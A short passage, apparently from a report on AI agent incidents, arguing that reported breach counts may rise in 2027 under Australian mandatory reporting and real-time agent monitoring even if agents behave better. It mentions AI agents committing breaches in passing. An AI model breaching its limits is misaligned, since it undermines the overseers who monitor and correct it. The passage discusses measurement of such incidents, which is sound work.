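The next few years' figures may also be hard to interpret, because the known incidents are only those that somebody looked for and found. If Australia makes reporting compulsory and more companies monitor their agents in real time, the number of reported breaches could rise in 2027 even if the agents behave better.
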